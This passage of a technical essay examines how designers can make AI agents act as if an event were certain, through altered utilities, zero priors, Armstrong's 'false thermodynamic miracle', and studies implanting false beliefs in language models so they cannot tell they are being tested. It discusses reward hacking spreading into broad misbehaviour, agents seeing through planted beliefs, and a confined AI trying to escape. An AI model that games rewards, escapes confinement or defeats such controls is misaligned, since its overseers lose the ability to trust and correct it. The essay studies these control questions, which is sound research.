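The multiplier applies to the odds the agent already has. If the machine thought the chance of docking was 2%, a multiplier of 99 would make it act as if the chance were about 67%. A designer who wants the agent to act on a particular probability therefore has to know what the agent believes. The effect also still holds after new evidence. If a radio message doubles the odds of docking from 1:99 to 2:99, the machine will go from acting on even odds to acting on odds of 2:1, just as a machine that believed in even odds would after the same message.

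### Paying a constant

Multiplying by 0 sets every outcome in a branch to 0, but any other constant would do. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this as their Theorem 13. Suppose one agent maximises a reward R and acts as if an unriggable event Z were impossible. It behaves in the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs that maximises

R′ = I × c + (1 − I) × R

where I is 1 if Z happens and 0 if it does not, and c is any constant. The accurate agent receives c whenever Z happens and R otherwise.

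The proof compares how the two agents score a policy π. The disbelieving agent conditions on Z not happening, so its score is

V_disbelief(π) = E[(1 − I) × R | π] / P(not Z)

The accurate agent keeps every course of events, and its score is

V_constant(π) = c × P(Z) + E[(1 − I) × R | π] = c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × V_disbelief(π)

Because Z is unriggable, P(Z) and P(not Z) are the same under every policy. The accurate agent's score is therefore the disbelieving agent's score times a positive constant, plus another constant. This doesn't change how policies rank, so the same policies are best for both agents.

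In the harbour example, let Z be the event that the ship stays away. The agent receives nothing if Z happens, and it scores clearing the quay at 0.10 and leaving it as it is at 0.06. If it received 1,000 when Z happens, the scores would be 990.10 and 990.06. Clearing scores 0.04 higher in both cases, because what the agent does to the quay doesn't affect whether it receives the 1,000.

The proof also holds after the agent has made observations, with the probabilities updated on them, so the two agents respond to evidence in the same way unless it makes Z certain. In that case, the disbelieving agent's formula divides by 0 and can't be used to choose an action, while the accurate agent is indifferent because it knows it will receive c whatever it does.

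### Which changes can stand in for which

A reply to *Utility vs Probability* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety discussion, addresses the general question of when a change of goal can replace a change of belief, and vice versa. It considers an agent that chooses between two acts in one of several possible worlds and whose utilities depend only on the final outcome.

Let M be a table with a row for each world and a column for each outcome. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of outcome j in world i under the first act, minus its probability under the second. Multiplying each entry in a row by the utility of its outcome and adding up the products gives (Mu)ᵢ, the advantage of the first act over the second in world i. If the agent gives world i a prior probability of pᵢ, and then sees evidence that had a probability of lᵢ in that world, it prefers the first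 act when

Σ pᵢ × lᵢ × (Mu)ᵢ > 0

The products pᵢ × (Mu)ᵢ stay the same as the evidence changes from one occasion to the next. They determine what the agent would choose after any evidence, so two agents with the same products always behave alike when given the same evidence.

Suppose the agent has beliefs p, and its designer wants it to act on different beliefs q. The designer needs new utilities u′ for which

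(Mu′)ᵢ = (qᵢ / pᵢ) × (Mu)ᵢ

in every world. Multiplying one branch by k is the simplest case. The designer can always find such utilities under two conditions. One is that the agent must not rule out a world that q treats as possible. If the machine gives docking a probability of exactly 0, no reward for a well-prepared quay will make it prepare.

The other condition is that M has a right inverse, which means that the designer can set the advantage in each world independently of the others. This requires more outcomes than worlds, but the reply has the requirement reversed and says the condition should hold in most practical cases because there will be more worlds than outcomes. With too few outcomes, the designer has too few utilities to adjust. Suppose the machine's goal depends only on whether the day ends in profit or loss. Clearing the quay brings a profit if the ship docks and a loss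 if it doesn't, and leaving it alone does the reverse. The choice then matters equally in both worlds, whatever profit is worth, so the designer cannot raise the stakes in one without raising them in the other. Armstrong's method avoids the problem because his utilities can depend on X, so a profit can have a different value when the ship docks than when it doesn't.

Beliefs are less flexible than goals, because changing a probability can make a world count for more or less, or for nothing, but cannot reverse which act is better in that world. For example, a saboteur whose preferences are the reverse of the owner's clears the quay on an ordinary evening to destroy the goods. A loyal harbourmaster would do the same if he wrongly thought that the ship was likely to come, so one evening's work wouldn't distinguish them. But if the ship then appears at the harbour mouth, the loyal man clears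 the quay and the saboteur leaves it cluttered. No prior beliefs could make the loyal man's choices match the saboteur's after every piece of evidence they might receive. The reply mentions a possible way round this, in which the agent cannot tell certain worlds apart, but doesn't work it out.

This limit addresses another reader's worry. Someone convinced that there is only one right goal might describe everybody with a different goal as pursuing the right one under false beliefs, and then demand that they correct their "errors". Armstrong replied that this would be hard, because presenting an agent that maximises some complicated utility as one that minimises it would mean redefining the entire universe.

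### Whether the changed goal is any safer

Armstrong preferred to change the goal because he thought that giving an AI false beliefs was dangerous, partly because the beliefs might not last. A reader objected that Armstrong's own derivation undermined this reason, because if the two methods give identical behaviour, one can't be dangerous and the other safe. The reader asked for a situation in which the methods led to different outcomes.

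Armstrong first answered that, when probabilities are at or near 0, an AI that concludes "I am in an impossible world" seemed to him more dangerous than one that concludes "I am in a world I cannot improve or worsen". The division by 0 in the proof of Theorem 13 partly supports this, but only when the probability is exactly 0. He then admitted that his real reason was weaker. All the suggestions he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail, so changing the goal "felt safer". The reader was not persuaded. He said that if the method really avoided those failures, there should be an example to show it, and he thought Armstrong was at best obscuring the problem.

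Armstrong later gave a better argument, about consistency. An agent's probabilities depend on one another, so a designer who changes one has to change others to match. In the harbour example, the ship docks only in good weather, which has a probability of 50%. If the designer raises the probability of docking to 50% and changes nothing else, the agent will believe that docking and good weather occur together only 1% of the time, even though docking never occurs without good weather. Changing the agent's utilities instead keeps its probabilities consistent because it doesn't alter them. Armstrong conceded that changing the agent's prior might still have the same result.

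The reader replied that a standard way of raising a probability keeps everything consistent. The designer multiplies the probability of every world in which the event happens by the same number and rescales the total to 1, as if the agent had observed evidence for the event. With a multiplier of 99, the probability of docking rises to 50% and that of good weather to about 75%. A machine with rescaled utilities acts on these same figures, including the one for the weather, even if its designer never considered the weather. Armstrong is right that changing a belief involves more choices. A designer could also raise the probability of docking by making the machine believe that a tug would bring the ship in, which would leave the probability of good weather at 1/2. But this shows only that beliefs offer more ways to go wrong, since a designer who picks the standard way gets the same behaviour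 as Armstrong's method gives.

The argument resumed in 2016 under Armstrong's *JFK was not assassinated*, where he gave a case in which changing a belief and changing a goal seemed to have different effects. If an AI starts with a probability of 2/3 that a coin will land heads, studying the coin will bring that probability back to 1/2. If it instead receives double the reward when the coin lands heads, it will act as if the probability were 2/3 however much data it collects. The commenter gjm answered that changing the utilities is more like altering a posterior, the probability an agent holds after seeing the evidence, than altering a prior.

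A designer could raise the AI's probability of heads to 2/3 by changing either its belief about the coin or its belief about the next toss. In the first case, the AI might give a one-third chance that the coin has two heads and a two-thirds chance that it is fair. A single tail in a trial toss would then prove that the coin is fair and return the probability of heads to 1/2. In the second case, the designer would leave the AI certain that the coin is fair but double the weight of every world in which the next toss lands heads. Trial tosses would not undo that change, so the AI would go on acting on 2/3, as it does with the doubled reward.

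gjm also gave the objection a general form. Suppose a certain false belief would lead an AI to some further conclusion, and so to a harmful act. An AI with a goal that exactly imitates the belief will behave as if it had drawn the conclusion, and will do the harm too. At the harbour, someone certain that the ship will dock, on hearing that it has turned back, decides that the message is wrong and keeps clearing. The machine draws no such conclusion but keeps clearing anyway. Armstrong accepted this. He stressed that the AI behaves as its designer wants until such evidence arrives, and suggested switching it off or changing its goal before then. Both agreed that nothing was left to dispute.

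While the changed goal is in force, it therefore makes the AI no safer than the matching belief would. Changing the goal does spare the designer the work of keeping the AI's beliefs consistent, and it leaves the AI with accurate beliefs it can use if someone later changes the goal again. gjm wondered whether there is a useful distinction between making something behave exactly as if it held a belief and making it hold that belief.

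### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

Decision theorists faced this difficulty long before it arose in AI. In the first half of the twentieth century, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept. Leonard Savage's axioms of 1954 seemed to make this possible. If a person's choices satisfy the axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits those choices, provided that each payoff has the same utility whatever else happens.

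The proviso turns out to carry all the weight. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows why with the same rescaling that Armstrong uses. Let p(s) be the probability of state s under Savage's method, and let q be any other set of probabilities that gives no state a probability of 0. Multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). Then

Σ p(s) × u = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u

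so q with the new utilities gives every option the same score as p with the old ones. Utilities that vary in this way with the state are called state-dependent, and no choice among bets can show whether a person has them. The harbour agent's utilities are an extreme case, because in one state they don't vary at all.

Baccelli borrows a two-currency example from Mark Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it does not. A man gives the event a probability of 1/2 and values dollars equally in either case. He is therefore indifferent between $10 if the event happens and $10 if it doesn't, and an observer who watches him bet in dollars correctly infers a probability of 1/2. If he bets in euros, he is indifferent between €20 if the event happens and €10 if it doesn't, since each would be worth $20. An observer who assumes that a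 euro is worth the same to him in both cases infers a probability of 1/3. The inferred probability therefore depends on which currency the observer assumes has the same value to him in both cases.

Both accounts are consistent with Savage's axioms. Choosing the one with constant utilities is a convention that may be sensible for people and small sums of money, but it is a poor one for a machine whose designer has deliberately given it a goal that depends on the state.

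### When the agent can affect the event

So far we have assumed that the agent cannot change the probability of the event. Suppose instead that the machine has a radio and can encourage the captain to come. An agent that is already certain the ship will come sees no point in calling. But the agent with the conditional goal scores 10 if the ship docks at a cleared quay, 6 if it docks at an uncleared one, and 0 if it stays away, so with the quay cleared, each extra percentage point of probability adds 0.1 to its expected score. If it had time for only one task, it would call the captain rather than clear the quay. Calling raises the chance from 1% to 2%, which gives an expected score of 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, while clearing the quay at the original chance gives 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. An agent certain of the ship would clear the quay, so the two agents no longer behave alike.

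Theorem 13 fails here because P(Z) depends on the policy, so the term c × P(Z) no longer cancels out. If the machine receives 20 whenever the ship stays away, it will use the radio to send the captain elsewhere.

The same thing happens with a multiplier. The zero point of a utility scale is normally arbitrary, but multiplying one branch makes it matter. Suppose the machine leaves the quay alone, which the owner values at 6 if the ship docks and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the docking branch by 99 raises the 6 to 594, so each extra percentage point of probability that the ship docks adds 5.94 to the machine's expected utility. Subtracting 10 from all the owner's utilities before multiplying changes none of his preferences, and docking is still better by 6, at −4 against −10. But multiplying by 99 turns the −4 into −396, and each extra percentage point now lowers the machine's expected utility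 by 3.86. The machine would accept a loss to keep away a ship that its owner wants. It makes the same choice between clearing the quay and leaving it alone in both versions, so a designer who had tested only that choice would not notice the mistake.

The economist Jacques Drèze argued that people's choices can separate their beliefs from their state-dependent utilities if their efforts to influence an event show how much they want it to happen. Baccelli agrees, but only under further assumptions, including that all ways of influencing the event are equally burdensome. He also argues that the beliefs of people who have no influence can sometimes be recovered if they judge each act by the worst of several probability estimates instead of maximising expected utility. He finds no solution for ordinary maximisers of expected utility who cannot affect the event.

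A designer who wants the imitation to work has the opposite aim from Drèze and needs a machine that shows no preference for or against the event. Armstrong's 2010 indifference method achieves this by giving the machine, when the ship stays away, as much utility as it expects from a docking, which is 10 if the quay has been cleared. That amount depends on how well the machine expects the unloading to go. *Utility vs Probability* therefore concludes that the designer needs access to the machine's own probabilities and cannot set the amount from outside, as he could a multiplier.

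## What happens to a belief that is really false

A designer could also leave the harbour machine's goal alone and make it believe that the ship will dock. If the machine had the owner's utilities and believed this firmly enough, it would clear the quay. But the belief has to withstand later evidence, such as a radio message or the sight of an empty berth. The obvious way to protect the belief is to start the machine with a probability of exactly 0 that the ship stays away.

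### A prior of zero

An agent's prior is the probability it gives a hypothesis before some piece of evidence arrives. Bayes' rule turns the prior of a hypothesis H into a new probability once the agent has seen evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If an agent assigns H a prior probability of 0, Bayes' rule keeps it at 0 after any evidence the agent thought possible. If the agent also thought the evidence impossible, the rule divides by 0 and gives no answer. The agent therefore needs some other explanation, however far-fetched, for everything it might see.

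A tiny prior behaves differently from a prior of zero. Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose two machines receive independent reports that the ship has gone to another port, and each report is 1,000 times as probable if the ship stays away as if it comes. One machine starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the ship stays away, and the other starts with a probability of zero.

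| Reports received | Probability that the ship stays away, from a tiny prior | The same, from a zero prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0 |

The designer gains little by making the prior smaller, since overcoming a prior of one in a billion would take only one more report. The reports have to be independent, because if one broken radio could have produced all three, the second and third add hardly any evidence.

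### Denying that Kennedy was assassinated

The zero in the last column never changes, but the machine's behaviour still can. In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong imagines an agent that assigns a prior of zero to President Kennedy ever being assassinated. If it had run his security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. After the shooting, it would have to treat the films as fakes, the witnesses as deluded and the body as a double's. It would also count the popular conspiracy theories as part of the cover-up, because in all of them somebody killed him.

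The false belief distorts related beliefs in these odd ways because of Bayes' rule. Evidence that cannot raise the probability of the excluded hypothesis raises the probability of other hypotheses that would explain it. The films and the witnesses therefore make an enormous plot to fake the president's death more probable, since such a plot would explain them.

The distortion then begins to fade. The agent tries to expose the plot and fails every time. Nobody confesses, and no document turns up. The agent starts to expect the next piece of evidence to point to an assassination too, because conspirators this capable have presumably faked that evidence as well.

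Suppose the agent doesn't know at first how skilled the conspirators are, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n checks that all pointed to an assassination, it should give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will do the same, which is 67% after one check, 92% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The agent still believes in the plot, but its predictions are now nearly the same as everybody else's.

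After enough checks, the agent also stops believing in a plot. Armstrong's alternative is that Oswald fired and missed, and the president's head exploded at that moment from unrelated natural causes. This miracle is extremely improbable, but it would leave a real body and real witnesses, so it would pass every check. Conspirators of unknown skill have only a 1 in n + 1 chance of passing n checks in a row. If the agent began by thinking a plot was a million times as probable as the miracle, the miracle becomes more probable after about a million checks. Once the agent accepts one miracle, it looks for others and finds none. It probably settles on a single, unrepeatable miracle that left no physical trace.

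By then the agent expects almost the same future as someone who accepts the standard story, even though the zero prior has changed what it believes about 1963. Armstrong calls the miracle a "scrambling point", where two different pasts lead into the same future. A designer usually wants a belief that changes what the agent expects without making it imagine a strange past.

However, normal predictions do not guarantee normal choices. Suppose the harbour machine can never give up the belief that the ship docked, and after a long search of the empty berth it concludes that the ship docked invisibly and left no trace. If its goal concerns cargo that people can see and use, it will stop clearing the quay, because invisible cargo needs no room. But if its goal depends only on whether the ship found a clear quay, it will keep destroying goods while predicting every observation correctly. It then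 behaves much like an agent that has accurate beliefs and acts on a remote chance of docking.

### The danger of a moderate investigation

A reader asked Armstrong whether an agent might cause trouble by investigating too little. He answered that the error is greatest after moderate investigation. An agent that never looks into the assassination has one false belief, which for most people affects very little. After some investigation it believes in a government capable of almost perfect deception, and after more it believes in miracles generally. Only a massive investigation narrows that belief to one particular miracle.

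The middle stages are worst because their beliefs apply to many other things. Someone who thinks the government can fake a president's death has reason to doubt the news, the courts and the census. Someone who believes in miracles generally has reason to doubt any forecast, but a single miracle that will never recur has no further consequences. Armstrong adds that the problem arises when the assassination bears on a prediction and the agent has few other relevant cases to learn from.

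His answer holds for most people, but not for an agent whose job depends on the false belief. The head of security in Dallas does the most damage when he sends the guards home, before any investigation. The harbour machine likewise destroys the goods on the first evening, before any investigation.

Another reader asked whether the agent would ever question its own sanity. Armstrong first said that such an agent has no model of itself, then conceded that it could have one. He thought a self-model would make no difference, because the agent can change its beliefs only by Bayes' rule, which cannot raise a probability of zero. The commenter Lumifer suggested letting the agent also go back over its reasoning and undo a step, as people do. This would benefit an agent that cannot be sure it has thought of every hypothesis, but it would also let the agent remove the belief its designer had planted.

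V_V, another commenter, expected a clever agent to get around the belief even without such a tool. An oracle convinced that nobody will read its answers could reason that people don't build oracles to ignore them. It might even work out that its makers had planted a false belief in it. It would then hold the belief only in a formal sense and behave as if it were false. V_V concluded that planted beliefs cannot give reliable control. Armstrong replied that his own oracle has no false belief, only a conditional goal. This defends his design but doesn't answer the objection for agents that do hold false beliefs, and Armstrong also warns in his post against trying to control an agent forever with a false fact.

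### Implanting a false fact in a language model

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Researchers cannot directly set one of its probabilities to 0, so they have to teach it the falsehood and then test how fully it believes it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives one reason to try. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so testers would like it to believe that it is already in ordinary use.

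The main study of how well this works is by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to implant 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta, and compared three methods:

- Prompting states the fact in the instructions that come before a conversation and leaves the model itself unchanged. The researchers had another model write 20 persuasive versions and used the most effective one.
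- Mechanistic editing alters the model's internal numbers where it seems to store an association, so that baking a cake, for example, leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model further on invented news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat the fact as true. The researchers used 40,000 of these for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

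They began each time with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true. This helps keep beliefs consistent. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of the year might change too, and the description can include whether it does.

The researchers then measured "belief depth", or how much an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. One group of tests checked whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, a model that really believed cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature in code for a smart oven and account for it in a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Prompting and document training both passed most of these tests, while mechanistic editing failed them. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about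 as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well when the model had to apply the fact indirectly.

False beliefs implanted by document training held up better when the model was challenged than those implanted by prompting. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed the protection of abortion rights from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. They then told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. The model still answered that the amendment had passed after document training, but gave the true result when the claim had only been prompted. Beliefs implanted by document training also mostly survived a four-turn debate against another model whose task was to expose their contradictions.

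More time to think made little difference. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens (roughly pieces of words) to question what it knew. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The last group of tests examined the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to sort statements into true and false. A probe trained on general knowledge classed most of the implanted facts as true, including those supplied only by prompting. A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in it, together with 20 facts it already knew. The researchers trained a probe on 59 of these subjects, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for each subject. The results for document training depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

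| Kind of false fact | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected them |
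| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected them |

The success in the top row is less impressive because the original model already found many of those falsehoods plausible. Even when the probe detects a falsehood, the model may still believe it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe was responding to words such as "surprising", which were more common in the invented documents than on ordinary web pages.

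A model trained on a blatant falsehood could also use it in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In general, the more probable a model had found a falsehood before training, the better the training worked.

### How an implanted fact responds to evidence

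When the researchers pointed out a known fact that contradicted an implanted one, the model often found a vague way to keep both, much as the Kennedy agent explains away the films. But unlike the Kennedy agent, the model responded to stronger evidence. When the researchers made it look as though the model had searched the web and found a full account of the true situation, its belief in the implanted fact fell substantially, which could not happen with a zero prior.

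This need not mean that the model had kept its old knowledge. A search result supporting the falsehood had a similarly strong effect on the original model, which knew it was false, so both models were giving great weight to whatever the search returned. Still, Slocum and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on an implanted belief must keep the model away from detailed evidence against it. That will be difficult with an agent that can look things up.

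Their results are less favourable to V_V's argument. Before implanting the facts, the researchers trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining the technique, and the implanted facts held just as well. A notice at the top of every document saying that its contents were false weakened the models' belief only in the blatant falsehoods. But the method failed when the researchers trained the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the facts were true. It learned to pretend, and went back to the truth once the instructions were gone. These models knew about the technique but had little training in questioning their own beliefs. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that future models may have more, so V_V's prediction about a much more capable agent remains open.

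### Later attempts

Training on documents requires a new round of training for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. They then gave the model new facts and counted how often it acted on them without citing its instructions as the source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

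The result was weaker than training on each fact separately. The model backed down more often when a user told it twice that it was wrong. It also did worse on facts about events after its training data ended, which had been the easiest to implant in the earlier study. It had no other knowledge of those events, so it tended to attribute the facts to its instructions. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning where it came from. The rate rose further, but they admit that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source. They also checked the model's intermediate activity for words such as "false" and "mistaken", and found little sign that it was treating the supplied facts as false.

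Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief would guide what a model learned afterwards. Models that learn to cheat in training, by exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, can become badly behaved in unrelated ways. Telling the model during that training that such cheating is acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by adding documents to the model's earlier training that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model then described cheating favourably, but it still became broadly badly behaved once it had learned to cheat. Asking only for its opinion would therefore have made the implant look successful. They conclude that documents can predictably add a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad conduct.

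### Planning on an implanted belief

Using a false claim in a plan takes more than repeating it or answering questions about it, but it is still weak evidence of believing the claim. In one test by Slocum and colleagues, a model had to improve a failing share-trading program. After training on documents about an invented tendency of traders to favour prices linked to the Fibonacci numbers, the model built the tendency into the program and cited the invented research. A model given the claim only in a prompt did much the same, even though it abandoned such claims under pressure.

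In a better test, the researchers put models in situations where acting on the false fact would cause real harm. Models told to pretend that the fact was true often stopped doing so in these situations. Models trained on documents kept treating it as true far more often, at least for earlier events and subtle technical errors. Of these experiments, this test is the closest to the harbour example, where the machine has to destroy goods because of what it believes.

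The experiments count how many answers agree with the implanted fact, but they do not measure how strong the belief is. In the harbour example, a machine with the owner's utilities has to be surer that the ship will dock before it clears the quay when the goods are worth more. If nine answers in ten agree with the implanted fact, the model might still act on a probability well above or below 90%, so a designer could not tell how much the goods would have to be worth for it to stop clearing the quay.

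The false belief may also fail to affect the agent's plans. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tried to implant beliefs about which kinds of behaviour earn a reward, leaving the model to decide how to respond. It reports that in early experiments the belief appeared reliably when the model was questioned directly, but often had no visible effect on later tasks. One possible reason is that believing a behaviour earns a reward does not by itself determine what to do, whereas believing that cakes bake at 450°F almost determines the oven setting. If so, it is harder to get a model to act on the false beliefs that matter most for planning than on isolated false facts.

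The training may also change the model's goals. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites evidence that training on synthetic documents damages a model's abilities and makes its preferences less coherent. If a model behaves differently afterwards, the cause may be the new belief or the damaged preferences.

The hardest beliefs to verify are those about the model's own situation, such as whether anyone is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger tried giving models claims of this kind in a few test scenarios, and their method did no better than ordinary instructions or a rewritten scenario. The small models they used often already acted on the ordinary instructions. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the models believed what they were told, since a model that merely goes along with such a claim behaves the same way as one that believes it.

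## What the agent does when the event fails to happen

An agent that falsely believes a ship will dock has to explain away an empty berth, but an agent with a conditional goal can accept that the ship has almost certainly gone elsewhere. It still destroys the goods on the quay if there is any chance left that the ship will dock. Armstrong set out to design an AI that acts as if an event were almost certain, though its makers know it is almost impossible, and he required the AI to react sensibly when the event didn't happen. His solution, which he called a false thermodynamic miracle, uses the remaining chance of the event instead of trying to remove it.

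### A signal in a noisy gas

Suppose a wire carries a signal through a noisy gas. The signal nearly always arrives intact, but very rarely the molecules move in a way that replaces it with a random one. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle, because so many molecules have to move in the right way by chance. Let ε be the probability of this event, and assume the AI can't change that probability.

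A second AI at the far end of the wire starts only if it receives one particular 100-bit code, the ON code, and erases itself if it receives any other. The first AI's utility is the same constant in every world where the signal arrives intact, so its choices affect its utility only in worlds where noise overwrites the signal. The makers then send the ON code. A random 100-bit string has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of matching that code, less than one in 10³⁰.

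| What happens on the wire | Probability | Do the first AI's choices matter to it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ON code arrives intact | 1 − ε | No |
| Noise replaces it with another code | ε(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | Yes |
| Noise replaces it with the ON code again | ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Yes |

Suppose some preparation gains the first AI an amount a if the second AI never starts, and costs it b if the second AI does start. It will prepare if

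ε(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) × a > ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × b

The ε cancels, so the AI prepares unless b is at least 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 times as large as a. It behaves as if the second AI would almost certainly not start, although it fully expects the second AI to start.

Then the ON code arrives, which rules out the middle row. The first AI is now nearly sure that the code came through intact, and assigns a probability of about ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to noise having replaced it with an identical code. Its choices matter to it only if noise replaced the code. The second AI has started in that case, as it has in the actual world, so the same actions are sensible in both. The first AI therefore drops its preparations and deals with a second AI that is switched on.

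The AI keeps working after the code arrives because noise could have produced the same code, so a miracle is still possible. One reader had expected it to stop, since its actions would no longer achieve anything for it. It would stop if the code's arrival ruled out a miracle altogether.

The AI knows beforehand that it will almost certainly reverse course. It goes ahead because in nearly all the worlds where it reverses, its actions don't affect its utility. It reverses in only a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the worlds where they do. It also has no reason to stop itself from reversing later, because if the ON code arrives in a world where its actions affect its utility, reversing serves its goal.

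Armstrong also uses random noise because he wants the AI to act as if the future were different without acting as if the past were different. Random noise is not evidence about earlier events. His Kennedy agent ended up with a "scrambling point", a miracle that joined two different pasts to the same future. A noisy wire is a scrambling point that the designer builds on purpose so that one past can lead to different futures.

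Armstrong also described a version without a wire. A powerful predictor runs a copy of the AI to find out which of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible codes the AI considers least likely, then sends that code. If several tie, the predictor sends the first. The predictor won't send any code that the AI thinks especially likely, so the AI seems forced to give them all the same probability. Its makers can then work out that the code will be all zeros, but the AI cannot give that code more than a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance. Armstrong preferred the wire because he was less sure about this version, where the AI might evade the computational restrictions or not spread its probabilities exactly evenly.

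### Making use of the leftover chance

The device would work at the harbour if the harbour office controlled the ship through such a wire. Suppose one code of 100 digits orders the ship away and any other code brings it in. The machine has the owner's utilities if noise overwrites the code, and a constant utility otherwise. The office sends the code that orders the ship away. In the evening the machine clears the quay, because the ship is nearly certain to dock if noise overwrites the code. In the morning it learns that the code arrived and the ship has gone. The only worlds that still matter to it are those where noise happened to produce the same code, and the ship has gone in those too. The machine therefore leaves any fresh goods on the quay, because it would lose 5 and gain nothing by clearing them.

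The owner still loses the first lot of goods. The machine has stopped acting for a case that didn't occur, but the device was never meant to stop it from preparing for that case.

The robot at the concert venue also depends on a small remaining chance that the event happened. Its rewards count only if a human checks the attendee, which happens one time in a hundred. Suppose it gives a wristband to someone who looks like an adult and receives no penalty. By the figures Armstrong and O'Rourke give, there is then a 2/299 chance, about 0.7%, that a human checked this person and found an adult. When the person reaches the bar, that chance is the robot's only reason to prefer serving adults. In the model, the robot can never learn that no human checked. If the venue announced this after each arrival, the robot would be indifferent between serving adults and serving children.

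At the bar, the remaining branch looks like the actual evening, since a customer with a wristband is standing there either way. At the harbour, if the captain turns back of his own accord, no remaining branch looks like what actually happened. The only worlds left in which the ship docks are ones where the message was false, and what the agent should do in those worlds would be a mistake on the actual quay.

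### How small the chance has to be

The residual probability δ is the chance that the ship will still dock despite the message that it has turned back. Under the original conditional goal, clearing the quay is better by 4δ, so further messages shrink this advantage but never reverse it.

If the owner's loss of 5 counted in full, the machine would clear the quay only when δ was above 5/9, the owner's threshold. It would stop in the morning, but it would not have cleared the quay at 1%.

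A designer might look for something in between, and count the no-ship branch at a fraction w of its real importance. Clearing then gains 4 if the ship docks and loses 5w if it doesn't, so it is better if 4δ > 5w(1 − δ), or

w < 4δ / (5(1 − δ))

In the evening, when the chance of docking is 1%, the machine prepares only if w is below about 0.008. In the morning, if δ is one in a million, it stops if w is above about 0.0000008. Any weight between these two figures produces a machine that prepares and then gives up. The upper figure is about 10,000 times the lower because the message is strong evidence, lowering the odds of docking by that factor. If a vague rumour only halved the odds, the upper figure would be only twice the lower, and the designer would have to know the machine's probabilities quite precisely to choose a weight within the range.

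The weight also determines how much the machine will destroy in the evening for the sake of a better unloading:

| Weight w on the no-ship branch | Stops clearing goods worth 5 once the chance of docking falls below | Most valuable goods it would destroy at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never stops | No limit |
| 0.0000001 | 1 in 8 million | About 404,000 |
| 0.005 | About 0.6% | About 8 |
| 1 (the owner's own view) | About 56% | About 0.04 |

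With a weight of 0.005, the machine stops in the morning as the owner would like, but in the evening it destroys goods worth up to 200 times what he would give up for the same chance of a better unloading. The low weight that makes it act as if the ship will come also makes it discount what is lost if the ship doesn't. Raising the weight reduces the waste, but once it reaches 0.008, the machine no longer prepares at all. To prepare however valuable the goods are, as if certain of the ship, the machine needs a weight of exactly 0, and then it never stops. Clearing the quay on the first evening, at a 1% chance, also leaves the owner 4.91 worse off on average than leaving it alone, whatever the machine's weight or reasons.

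A reader of Armstrong's proposal pointed out that the altered AI would be motivated to give up anything in the likely branch for a gain in the unlikely one. At the harbour, a trader could offer the machine a benefit worth 1 if the ship docks, in return for everything the owner has if it does not. A machine with a weight of 0 would accept, while one with a weight of 0.005 would accept only if the owner's possessions were worth less than about 2.

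The reader was thinking of an AI confined to a computer for testing, and expected it to try to escape. Another reader replied that an AI with the altered goal is no more likely to escape than the original AI would be if it believed in the miracle. That is correct, since the two behave alike. But this is little comfort to the owner, because the original AI with accurate beliefs would have refused the trader's offer.

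### A second goal

If the trouble is that the machine wants nothing in the no-ship branch, the obvious remedy is to give it something to want there. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a compound reward, which assigns a separate goal to each of several unriggable events. With two branches it is

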